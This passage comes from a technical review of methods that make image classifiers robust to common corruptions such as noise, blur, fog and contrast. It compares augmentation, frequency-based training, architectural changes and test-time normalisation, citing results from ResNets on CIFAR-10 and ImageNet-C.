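Rusak and colleagues argue that this correlated noise differs enough from the benchmark's noise for the benchmark's overall score to be a fair test of generalisation. The detailed results give some reason to doubt this. The network trained on correlated noise scored 64 to 65% on the three noise corruptions, higher than the network trained on plain Gaussian noise, but the two scored almost the same on the other corruptions (47.0% and 47.1%). Compared with Gaussian training, the elaborate procedure therefore improved robustness to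 little besides noise.

Adding stylised images to the training data, with batches of 25% clean, 30% stylised and 45% noisy images, raised accuracy to 52.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 74.1%. Training with stylised images and plain Gaussian noise gave about 52%, so most of this result does not require a noise generator either.

### Converting noise lengths into σ

To measure tolerance to noise, Rusak and colleagues drew a noise pattern for each test image and increased its strength until the network's label was wrong. They report the median length of the change. Dividing a length by √150,528, or 388, gives the standard deviation of the change after clipping. The σ set before clipping must be larger, because clipping shortens strong noise. The last column estimates this σ by assuming that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For σ = 0.5, this assumption gives a length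 of 134.9, compared with the measured 135.0.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Median length | Standard deviation after clipping | σ before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 136.7 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Adversarial noise training made the network tolerate nearly five times as much Gaussian noise as ordinary training did. The middle row is more surprising because half of the images caused an error at less than half the noise strength used in training. The search starts from the clean image and passes through every weaker noise level, but this network had seen only clean images and images with σ = 0.5. It probably overfitted to that strength, which would also explain why training on several strengths gave better results on the benchmark's Gaussian noise.

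### Patch Gaussian

Lopes and colleagues tried to keep clean accuracy in another way, by adding noise to only part of each image. Their method, Patch Gaussian, works as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the image as the centre of a square patch. The patch may extend past the edge.
2. Draw σ at random between 0 and a maximum.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with this σ to every pixel in the patch, and clip the values.

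With a very large patch, Patch Gaussian is ordinary noise augmentation. With very strong noise, it resembles Cutout, which blanks out a square and forces the network to use the rest of the image. On CIFAR-10, Cutout raised clean accuracy but did not improve robustness, whereas noise on the whole image improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The best settings for Patch Gaussian were between these extremes, with patches about 25 pixels wide on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images and σ up to 1.0.

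On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet (one with more filters per layer) reached 96.6% clean accuracy when trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of each image. It reached 96.2% with ordinary training and 94.1% with noise on the whole image. Mean corruption error, measured relative to ordinary training, was 80% with Patch Gaussian and 89% with noise on the whole image. Because Patch Gaussian leaves the rest of each image clean, the network can keep using fine detail there while learning to rely on it less in noisy regions.

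The gains on ImageNet were smaller. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 75.3% to 71.4%, and its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4% to 76.0%. The larger ResNet-200's mean corruption error fell from 67.5% to 60.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The three noise corruptions account for slightly less than half of ResNet-50's overall gain. Averaged over only the other corruptions, its error fell from 76.3% to 73.6%.

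### AugMix

AugMix does not use noise at all. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, apply simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels. They left out operations that overlap with the benchmark, including changes of contrast and brightness. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, so the method blends several short ones:

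1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, which gives three altered copies.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and average the copies with these weights.
4. Draw a random number *m* between 0 and 1, and add *m* times the original to (1 − *m*) times the average.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.43. If *m* is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.43, or about 0.65.

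The procedure makes two such versions of every training image. The network classifies the original and both versions, which gives three lists of probabilities, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, with the average *M*. The training error is the usual one for the original image plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_3\Vert M]\bigr)$$

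where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With only two categories and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for "cat", the divergence is 0.137. With 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 it is 0.007, and with three identical answers it is zero. The penalty thus pushes the network to give the same answer to all three versions.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes, using a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Applying a single random chain of operations to the training images lowered it to 17.0%, and blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%. The full method, which adds the consistency penalty, lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from variety in the training images. Error on clean images also fell slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%.

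On ImageNet, AugMix raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6% and lowered its mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. Adding stylised images lowered the error further, to 64.9%, but reduced clean accuracy to 74.8%. Small differences between papers mean little unless one group has tested both methods, because groups report different errors for the same method. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the original benchmark had an error of 76.7%, compared with 80.6% here, and Rusak and colleagues measured 65% for the released AugMix network.

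In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, AugMix has the highest clean accuracy. When the noise corruptions are excluded, its accuracy on corrupted images is within 0.2 points of the best combined method, which has 3.4 points lower clean accuracy. Training with noise at σ = 0.5 gives much higher accuracy than AugMix on noisy images (58% against 41% for Gaussian noise) and slightly higher accuracy on frosted-glass blur and JPEG compression, but it does not beat AugMix on any other corruption.

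### Do the gains extend to unfamiliar corruptions?

Training images can resemble a benchmark's corruptions even when those corruptions are left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on blended copies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Those trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. Several shifted copies laid over one another look like a blurred picture, so the geometric training had included images close to motion-blurred ones.

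They then measured the resemblance. An ordinarily trained network turns each image into a list of features, the values in its last layer before the output. For any alteration *t*, *f*(*t*) is the average change it causes in these features over 100 images. The distance between a training method and a corruption *c* is

$$d=\min_{a}\,\bigl\lVert f(a)-\overline{f}_c\bigr\rVert$$

where *a* runs over 100,000 alterations that the method might produce, and the second term is the average of *f* over random instances of the corruption. Only the closest alteration counts, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

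Researchers trained a network with each of the 512 sets that can be formed from nine simple image operations. They then compared each network's errors on a corruption with the distance between its training images and that corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so networks whose training images were closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features used to measure distance represent it poorly.

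Sets with more operations are more varied and also more likely to come close to any given corruption, so variety might explain part of the correlation. But variety cannot easily explain why the effects are so specific. Solarising, which inserts bright pixels, brought the training images closer to impulse noise but hardly changed their distance from motion blur. Sideways shifts brought the images closer to motion blur, with little effect on their distance from impulse noise.

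This helps to explain AugMix's results. AugMix blends shifted copies of an image but applies no blur, and motion blur is among the corruptions on which it improved most. Rusak and colleagues also note that posterised images look like heavily compressed JPEGs.

To test this directly, Mintun and colleagues built benchmarks from corruptions that are far from those of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by this measure. Methods designed for robustness did considerably worse on them, although some still beat ordinary training. A better score on ImageNet-C is therefore good evidence of robustness to similar corruptions but only weak evidence of robustness in general. The LAION-C paper later made much the same argument about models trained on web images.

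Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on images with defocus blur by eight points, although the two corruptions look nothing alike. The frequency account fits this result better than resemblance does, since noise and blur both make fine detail unusable. A training method can thus help either by showing the network something like the corruption or by reducing its reliance on the cues that the corruption removes.

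### The disagreement over adversarial training

Adversarial training also alters the training images, and researchers disagree about whether it helps with ordinary corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that another group had trained this way on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% |
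| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% |

Fog and contrast account for almost half of the ten-point fall. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, fell from 45.0% to 35.0%, again mainly because of fog and contrast. In the same researchers' tests on clean images, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard version. Both versions therefore kept about half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and much of the fall reflected a general loss of accuracy.

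Results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 27.2% but raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. Kireev and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that adversarial training helped when the perturbations were small and their size was well chosen.

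These findings are compatible if the size of the perturbation matters as much in adversarial training as σ does in noise training. Rusak and colleagues tuned σ for corruptions, but for adversarial training they used networks that others had already trained to withstand deliberate attacks. Training with large perturbations discourages a network from using many helpful cues, and the resulting loss of clean accuracy can outweigh any gain in robustness. Their result is evidence against using such networks for noisy or foggy images, but it does not rule out adversarial training with smaller perturbations.

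Noise training gave some protection against adversarial perturbations. When an attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 18.1% of images correctly, compared with 28.1% for the one trained on noise with σ = 0.5. Adversarial training reached 58.5%.

### Randomness inside the network

Researchers can also add randomness to the network during training and leave the images unaltered. *Brain research* (October 2026), an announcement on the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, described work by Antonino Greco and Markus Siegel in Tübingen under the title "How randomness makes artificial vision more reliable". An earlier version of the work, *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment in detail.

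The researchers trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each network processed an image in ten steps, with every layer receiving its own output from the previous step. Half of the networks also had a feedback connection from the top layer to the first, modelled on connections in the brain. The researchers trained half of each group with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step. All the networks had about 1.6 million parameters, and there were ten copies of each type, so neither size nor favourable random initialization explains the differences between types.

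The test images contained strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.8) on 5% to 95% of their pixels. Networks with feedback did worse than those without it when neither used dropout, but better when both did. The networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate of all four types as the noise increased. They also did best under strong adversarial perturbations, but Greco and colleagues computed these against a separate small network, which is a fairly weak attack.

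Not every form of randomness helped. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026), an account of the version published in the journal *Patterns*, describes a control in which Gaussian noise on the networks' internal signals replaced dropout. Those networks were less robust, and feedback gave them no advantage. Leaving dropout on during testing also lowered accuracy for every type. The benefit seems to come from how dropout shapes learning in a network with feedback.

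The noise test was also easier than classifying a single noisy photograph. The researchers drew new noise at each of the ten steps, and averaging ten independent samples reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about three. All four types of network had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but their absolute accuracy is a poor guide to how well they would classify one grainy photograph.

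It is also unclear whether the method would work at a useful scale. The networks labelled only about 70% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with more than 96% for the wide ResNet above. Maier adds that the loss of clean accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, so the loss could be considerable on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

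## Frequency-aware training, filtering and adjustment at test time

Noise augmentation only indirectly changes which frequencies a network uses. Other methods target frequencies directly by adding wave patterns to training images, changing the network, or adjusting the input or the network at test time. Rusak and colleagues' noise augmentation recipe is a strong baseline for these methods. A ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise on half of its images reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 75.9% on clean images.

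### Wave patterns in the training images

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added one more operation to AugMix's mixture of rotations, shifts and similar changes. The new operation adds a single grating with random frequency, phase and strength. There are more fine gratings than coarse ones, so they draw the frequency uniformly to keep high frequencies from dominating. The table gives error rates for a wide ResNet, averaged over four training runs:

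| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| Gratings only | 6.3% | 18.1% | 27.8% | 46.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 36.3% |
| AugMix with gratings | 5.2% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 34.8% |

Gratings alone removed a third of the errors on CIFAR-10-C, but adding them to AugMix gained only one point. Accuracy under low contrast and impulse noise was lower than with AugMix alone.

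The effect on gratings was far larger. When the researchers added the single most harmful grating of length 2 to every CIFAR-10 test image, the error rate was 83% for the network trained with AugMix alone and 15% for the one also trained with gratings. A network can become almost insensitive to individual gratings but improve only slightly on ordinary corruptions, so a better Fourier heat map does not prove better corruption robustness. Soklaski and colleagues raise the same doubt.

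Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, use gratings differently, and their method depends on batch normalisation. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, normalise the values in each channel by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. During training, the network calculates both from the current batch and keeps running averages for later use. Images covered in gratings would distort these averages, so the method keeps a second set for them:

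1. For each colour channel, draw a random frequency and direction. Draw the strength from an exponential distribution, which makes strong gratings rare.
2. Add the gratings to a copy of the training image and clip the values.
3. Run the ordinary image through the network with the main normalisation statistics, and the copy with the second set.
4. Average the two errors and adjust the parameters.

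The second set of statistics improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 94.2% on clean images and 73.7% on corrupted ones after ordinary training. Training with gratings gave 92.4% and 83.3% with shared statistics, and 94.7% and 88.2% with separate statistics.

The next table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. PRIME is an augmentation method that draws image transformations from deliberately broad random distributions. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark that Mintun and colleagues built from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

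| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 39.2% | 39.9% |
| Gratings | 76.5% | 46.2% | 47.6% |
| AugMix | 74.7% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| AugMix with gratings | 75.6% | 50.6% | 51.8% |
| PRIME | 72.1% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| PRIME with gratings | 74.5% | 53.9% | 54.2% |

Training with gratings improved accuracy by 7.7 points on corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, slightly more than on ImageNet-C itself, so resemblance to that benchmark cannot explain the gain. Accuracy on clean images rose for ResNet-50 but fell from 68.9% to 68.2% for the smaller ResNet-18. The method doubles the computation per training step, and this extra training, which the ordinary network did not receive, may account for some of the improvement on clean images.

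The main comparisons do not include noise augmentation. On ImageNet-C, gratings alone score 3.2 points lower than the tuned Gaussian noise recipe. Gratings combined with PRIME score 4.5 points higher than that recipe, but with lower clean accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to PRIME might have worked as well as adding gratings.

### A penalty on sensitivity to fine detail

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, altered what the network responds to instead of altering the images. For each training image, they calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the error. These values form a map called the Jacobian. A map with broad patches means the network is sensitive to coarse changes, and a grainy map means it is sensitive to fine ones.

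They then took the Fourier transform of the map and combined the strengths *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>*l*</sub>, from the lowest frequency to the highest, into one number. For a single row of the spectrum, it is

$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 have exponents of 1, 0 and −1 and give *B* = 4. The reverse order, 1, 2 and 4, gives a quarter. The full method adds up *B* over all rows and columns, and training subtracts a multiple of its logarithm from the error. A negative multiple pushes the network towards high frequencies instead.

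The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three of its corruptions for ResNet-18. "Adversarial" refers to a simple one-step form of adversarial training.

| | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 48.7% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary, pushed to low frequencies | 93.1% | 54.3% | 86.6% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial, pushed to high frequencies | 83.2% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 50.9% |
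| Adversarial | 84.8% | 69.4% | 63.0% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial, pushed to low frequencies | 79.9% | 76.6% | 56.6% | 42.0% |

In the last three rows, accuracy under noise rises as accuracy in fog and low contrast falls. Some figures varied by several points between training runs, but the order is the same for all three corruptions. This pattern is fairly direct evidence that frequency reliance contributes to the trade-off, because the penalty acts on the network and not on the images.

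The penalty is weak as a practical method. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy under shot noise by 4.7 points, whereas noise augmentation gained about 25 points in the CIFAR-10 tests by Yin and colleagues. It also made each training step almost four times slower on a larger dataset. Chan and colleagues did not compare the penalty with noise augmentation, and they stated that their aim was to study the mechanism rather than to achieve the best results.

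### Pairing two specialists

If making a network more robust to noise makes it less robust to fog, and vice versa, combining two specialized networks could help. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, and averaged their predicted probabilities.

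They fine-tuned the high-frequency specialist on images with Gaussian noise and blur. They also added a penalty on the total variation of the feature maps in its first layer, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\lvert x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}\rvert+\lvert x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}\rvert$$

The row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 has a total variation of 4, while the row 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 has a total variation of 20. The penalty therefore discourages rapid oscillation much more than a single sharp edge, which a low-pass filter would blur. The low-frequency specialist was a network fine-tuned on images with altered contrast.

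The table gives error rates for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories. All the networks also trained with AugMix.

| | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix only | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| Variation penalty | 14.8% | 35.9% |
| Noise and blur | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| Contrast | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| Two networks, AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Two networks, each with noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
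| Noise-and-blur specialist with contrast specialist | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same pair, with variation penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

In a direct comparison, training with noise and blur gave a lower error than the variation penalty on both clean and corrupted images. The noise had a σ of 0.08 (or 0.28 if the quoted figure is a variance), which is weaker than the 0.5 that Rusak and colleagues preferred, so tuning it might reduce the error further.

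The best pair's error on corrupted images was 13.2 points lower than that of two AugMix networks. Most of this gain came from the choice of training images. Training both networks on noise, blur and contrast accounted for 10.1 points, while specialisation alone added 0.6 and the variation penalty 2.5.

The contrast specialist's training improved accuracy under fog, frost and altered brightness without reducing accuracy on clean images, whereas training with noise that had the spectrum of fog had made fog errors more common. Training can therefore improve robustness to low-frequency corruptions if the training images are changed in a suitable way.

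On the full ImageNet, a pair of ResNet-50 specialists reached a clean error of 22.7% and a mean corruption error of 47.9%, compared with 24.0% and 51.9% for two identical networks. The identical networks lacked the extra training on noise, blur and contrast, so the specialists' lower errors could be due to that training, to specialisation, or to both. Both pairs need twice as much computation per image as a single network.

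### Anti-aliased downsampling

Networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, often by keeping every second value in each direction. This can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, which is uniformly dark. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, which is uniformly bright. Later layers then receive completely different signals from two nearly identical images.

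The textbook remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before discarding values. If each value is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, a row of alternating 0s and 1s becomes 0.5 throughout, whether it starts with 0 or 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) inserted such a filter just before the network discards values. Max-pooling, which takes the largest value in a small neighbourhood, still runs before the filter, at full resolution.

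ImageNet accuracy rose across several architectures, and the networks became more robust to noise and blur and more stable when the image shifted. Unlike a low-pass filter on the input, this filter removes only detail that the smaller feature map cannot represent, which may be why it did not reduce clean accuracy.

Blurring before subsampling is an incomplete remedy. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that it guarantees stability only in linear systems. Networks also apply nonlinear operations, such as setting negative values to zero, which create sharp corners whose high frequencies can cause aliasing again. Azulay and Weiss found that blurring helped networks trained on ImageNet much less than it helped in their other tests.

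One fixed filter also blurs every part of an image equally. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) describes a layer that predicts different filter weights for each location, so it can smooth a noisy area heavily and preserve an edge elsewhere. The layer improved accuracy and stability under shifts over the baselines.

### Selecting stable filters during training

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of individual pathways in a network, where a pathway is the route from the image to one channel of a layer. The measure is how much a pathway's output changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the image. In ResNet-18, the share of stable pathways fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones under both noise and fog.

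To test whether stable pathways matter for robustness, they switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first stage's filters, then retrained only the final classification step on clean images. The networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption. As with the relative scores on ImageNet-C, a smaller drop in accuracy is only a partial measure of robustness.

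Their training method, which acts only on the first stage, works as follows:

1. At five points early in training, compare the filters' responses to clean images and to corrupted copies.
2. Save the set of filters with the best score so far. The score rewards similar responses, plus a bonus for later sets, which tend to distinguish categories better.
3. Keep the more stable half of the saved filters. Replace the rest with copies of the stable ones, with shuffled channels and flipped or transposed weights.
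4. Put these filters into the network and continue ordinary training.

Each comparison takes about a third of a second, while one pass through the training data takes 38 minutes. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, and its mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 72.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method consistently trades clean accuracy for robustness.

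Combined with AugMix, the method lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1%, but raised it from 74.8% to 75.4% on Mintun and colleagues' corruptions, which are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. The main comparisons cover nine other approaches to robust training, including Saikia and colleagues' variation penalty, which on its own scored 39.8%, only 0.6 points above ordinary training. They omit tuned noise augmentation, which gained almost three times as much on ImageNet-C while losing less accuracy on clean images.

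### Learning from event cameras

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures a moving outline clearly but nothing from a uniform, motionless surface. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used such recordings to train an ordinary classifier to rely more on edges.

They started with a network, the teacher, that others had trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. They then trained a second network, the student, on the original photographs to predict both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for all categories. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the teacher's tendencies, such as which categories it treats as similar.

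The teacher labelled only 48.4% of its own test recordings correctly. A ResNet-34 student trained with its guidance scored 69.7% on clean photographs, compared with 73.9% after ordinary training. Removing colour reduced the guided student's accuracy less, to 64.6%, compared with 62.4% for the ordinarily trained network. The guided student also classified cue-conflict images by shape more often.

Kihara and colleagues also compared the student with other robust networks of the same architecture under noise confined to high frequencies. They report the points lost, and subtracting these from clean accuracy gives the last column:

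| Training of ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy | Points lost under noise | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 29.6 | 44.3% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 12.2 | 57.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 16.2 | 58.2% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 72.2% | 10.3 | 61.9% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 1.5 | 64.5% |

The event-camera student lost fewer points of accuracy when noise was added than the network trained on Gaussian noise, but it was less accurate both with and without noise. It was still the only network to improve on ordinary training in all four tests, which covered altered colours, sketches, high-frequency noise and transfer to other datasets.

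Kihara and colleagues measured the share of clean accuracy that each network kept. The student kept a larger share than the ordinary network under mild pixelation, but a smaller share under strong pixelation. Large blocks break an object's outline into steps, while small blocks leave it mostly intact. JPEG compression, which removes fine texture but leaves the main edges, did not reverse the student's advantage.

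By contrast, low-pass filtering greatly improved accuracy on pixelated images in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Relying on edges is therefore quite different from relying on low frequencies, though both reduce the use of fine texture.

A stronger training recipe removed most of the student's advantage under noise. With this recipe, the ordinary network reached 75.9% accuracy on clean images and the student 70.8%, while high-frequency noise reduced the student's accuracy by only 4.2 points less than the ordinary network's. By these figures, the student was about a point less accurate than the ordinary network under noise.

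### Filtering the test image

The simplest adjustment at test time is to filter the noise out of the image. A low-pass filter that keeps a square half as wide as the spectrum removes three quarters of the energy of Gaussian noise, which halves its standard deviation. But it also removes detail that the classifier may need. A low-pass filter lowered the accuracy of Jo and Bengio's ordinary CIFAR-10 network on clean images by 18 points, so filtering would help only if the noise lowered accuracy by more than that.

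Denoising programs are designed to remove noise and keep edges, but they can still erase useful detail and introduce artefacts absent from the network's training data. Saikia and colleagues give this as one reason for applying their variation penalty during training. Their other reason is that total-variation denoising is slow, because it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every test image.

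Training the network with the same filter avoids much of the mismatch. Yin and colleagues tested both this method and noise augmentation. The two had almost the same average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the filter did far worse under shot noise and had slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

### New normalisation statistics

Another option is to adjust the network instead of the image. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 during training, but noise raises them to 5 and 2. A value of 6 is only slightly above average for the noisy images, at (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. If the network uses the stored training mean and standard deviation, it calculates (6 − 2)/1 = 4, an extreme value that the next layer may never have received in training.

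Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct this by estimating the statistics again from unlabelled test images. A few images give an unreliable estimate, so they blend it with the stored statistics. With *n* test images, the new mean is

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

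and the variance follows the same rule. The number *N* sets how much the stored values count. If *N* is 16 and 32 test images are available, the test images contribute two thirds.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that about 32 images were enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. This nearly matches tuned noise augmentation and requires no retraining. The adjustment also raised the accuracy of networks that were already robust from 58.1% to 63.3%. In tests by Saikia and colleagues, it lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 47.9% to 41.2% for their pair of specialist networks. Training and adjustment therefore complement each other to some extent.

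These gains require a group of images with the same corruption. If half the images in a batch are clean and half are noisy, the average statistics fit neither half. An unusual mix of objects can shift the statistics even when the images are clean. The method suits a camera that sends many frames in the same fog better than a website that receives unrelated photographs one at a time.

Detecting the corruption in each image could remove the need for a batch. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) detects the corruption type with a small three-layer network that takes the amplitudes of the image's Fourier spectrum as input. Most corruption types have a recognisable average spectrum, and adding the phase helped little. The main network then uses normalisation statistics suited to the detected type.

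*FFT-based Selection and Optimization of Statistics for Robust Recognition* (Camuffo, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) presents FROST, which similarly uses high-frequency features to identify the corruption and then selects statistics for each layer. Its largest relative improvement over competing methods on ImageNet-C was 37.1%. The benchmark's corruption types are known in advance, and a detector that chooses among known types has no correct choice for an unfamiliar one. Accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore probably overstates the benefit when corruptions are unexpected.

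### When low frequencies are the problem

Most of these methods make networks less sensitive to fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* gives a counterexample from tasks where the label depends on a surface pattern, such as recognising fabrics, types of ground and stained tissue.

The researchers used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. It arranges the waves in a grid, with the lowest frequency in the top left corner, and each diagonal of the grid holds waves of similar fineness. The main experiment had three steps:

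1. Set the first few diagonals to zero in all training and test images, and transform the result back into pixels.
2. Train a new network from scratch for each number of removed diagonals, and record its accuracy.
3. Remove single diagonals from the test images of a trained network to find out how much accuracy depends on each.

Ordinary ResNet-50 networks relied heavily on the first few diagonals in all the texture tasks. Removing them raised accuracy on uncorrupted images by up to 10%, even though the images then contained less information. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. The researchers call this reliance a shortcut because the network learns an easy cue, such as shading or a camera effect, instead of finer patterns that predict the label better.

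For ground types, accuracy averaged over six training settings was 69.0% with all frequencies, 76.0% without the first diagonal and 76.8% without the first four. The first diagonal contains only one value per colour channel, the channel's average brightness, so most of the improvement came from removing a simple cue, each photograph's average colour. Random changes of brightness and colour during training might achieve much the same, which the experiment does not rule out.

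The shortcut explains why even mild fog reduced accuracy so much on these tasks. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%, partly because filtering the test images in the same way also removed much of the fog. Under Gaussian blur, networks that had learned from finer patterns sometimes did better, because these patterns are more informative, and sometimes worse, because the blur destroyed them.

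Removing low frequencies also helped with some photographs of objects. The researchers trained networks on animals, flowers and other objects in four kinds of setting, such as grass or autumn scenery, and tested them in a fifth. Accuracy rose by 8% in one such test and 4% in another. On images of satellite views and galaxies, removing low frequencies reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised average accuracy under corruption by 3 to 7%.

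Removing frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three texture datasets, but lowered it for both vision transformers on fabrics. Results also varied among large pretrained models. On ground types, DINOv2 gained up to 1.5%, the larger DINOv3 stayed about the same at first, and CLIP lost accuracy sharply. The researchers present the method as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a finished solution.

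Suppressing high frequencies is therefore a bad general rule. On a texture task, it removes some of the best evidence for the label and leaves the network dependent on shading and average colour, which fog and lighting easily change. A developer who checks only clean accuracy could easily conclude that the filter is harmless. When the researchers removed high frequencies from the texture images, accuracy barely changed, because the networks had hardly used those frequencies.

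Shrinking images has a similar effect. When the researchers reduced the ground photographs from 224 to 56 pixels wide, the accuracy that depended on the first diagonal rose from 28% to 47%. Developers often shrink images to save computation, but on a texture task this can strengthen the shortcut before training begins.

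## Comparisons across many trained models

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing in one or two networks. This is the best way to find a cause, but the result may hold only for those networks. Researchers have published hundreds of trained classifiers, and testing many of them shows whether a property such as shape bias generally correlates with robustness.

Comparisons across published models are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. A large transformer usually has more training data and heavier augmentation than an old ResNet, so if it handles noise better, the comparison alone can't show why. Models also come in families, so fifteen networks trained with nearly the same recipe may provide little more evidence than two or three, even though they count as fifteen data points. Even a very strong correlation can be misleading, like the one Shao and colleagues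 found between frequency reliance and adversarial robustness.

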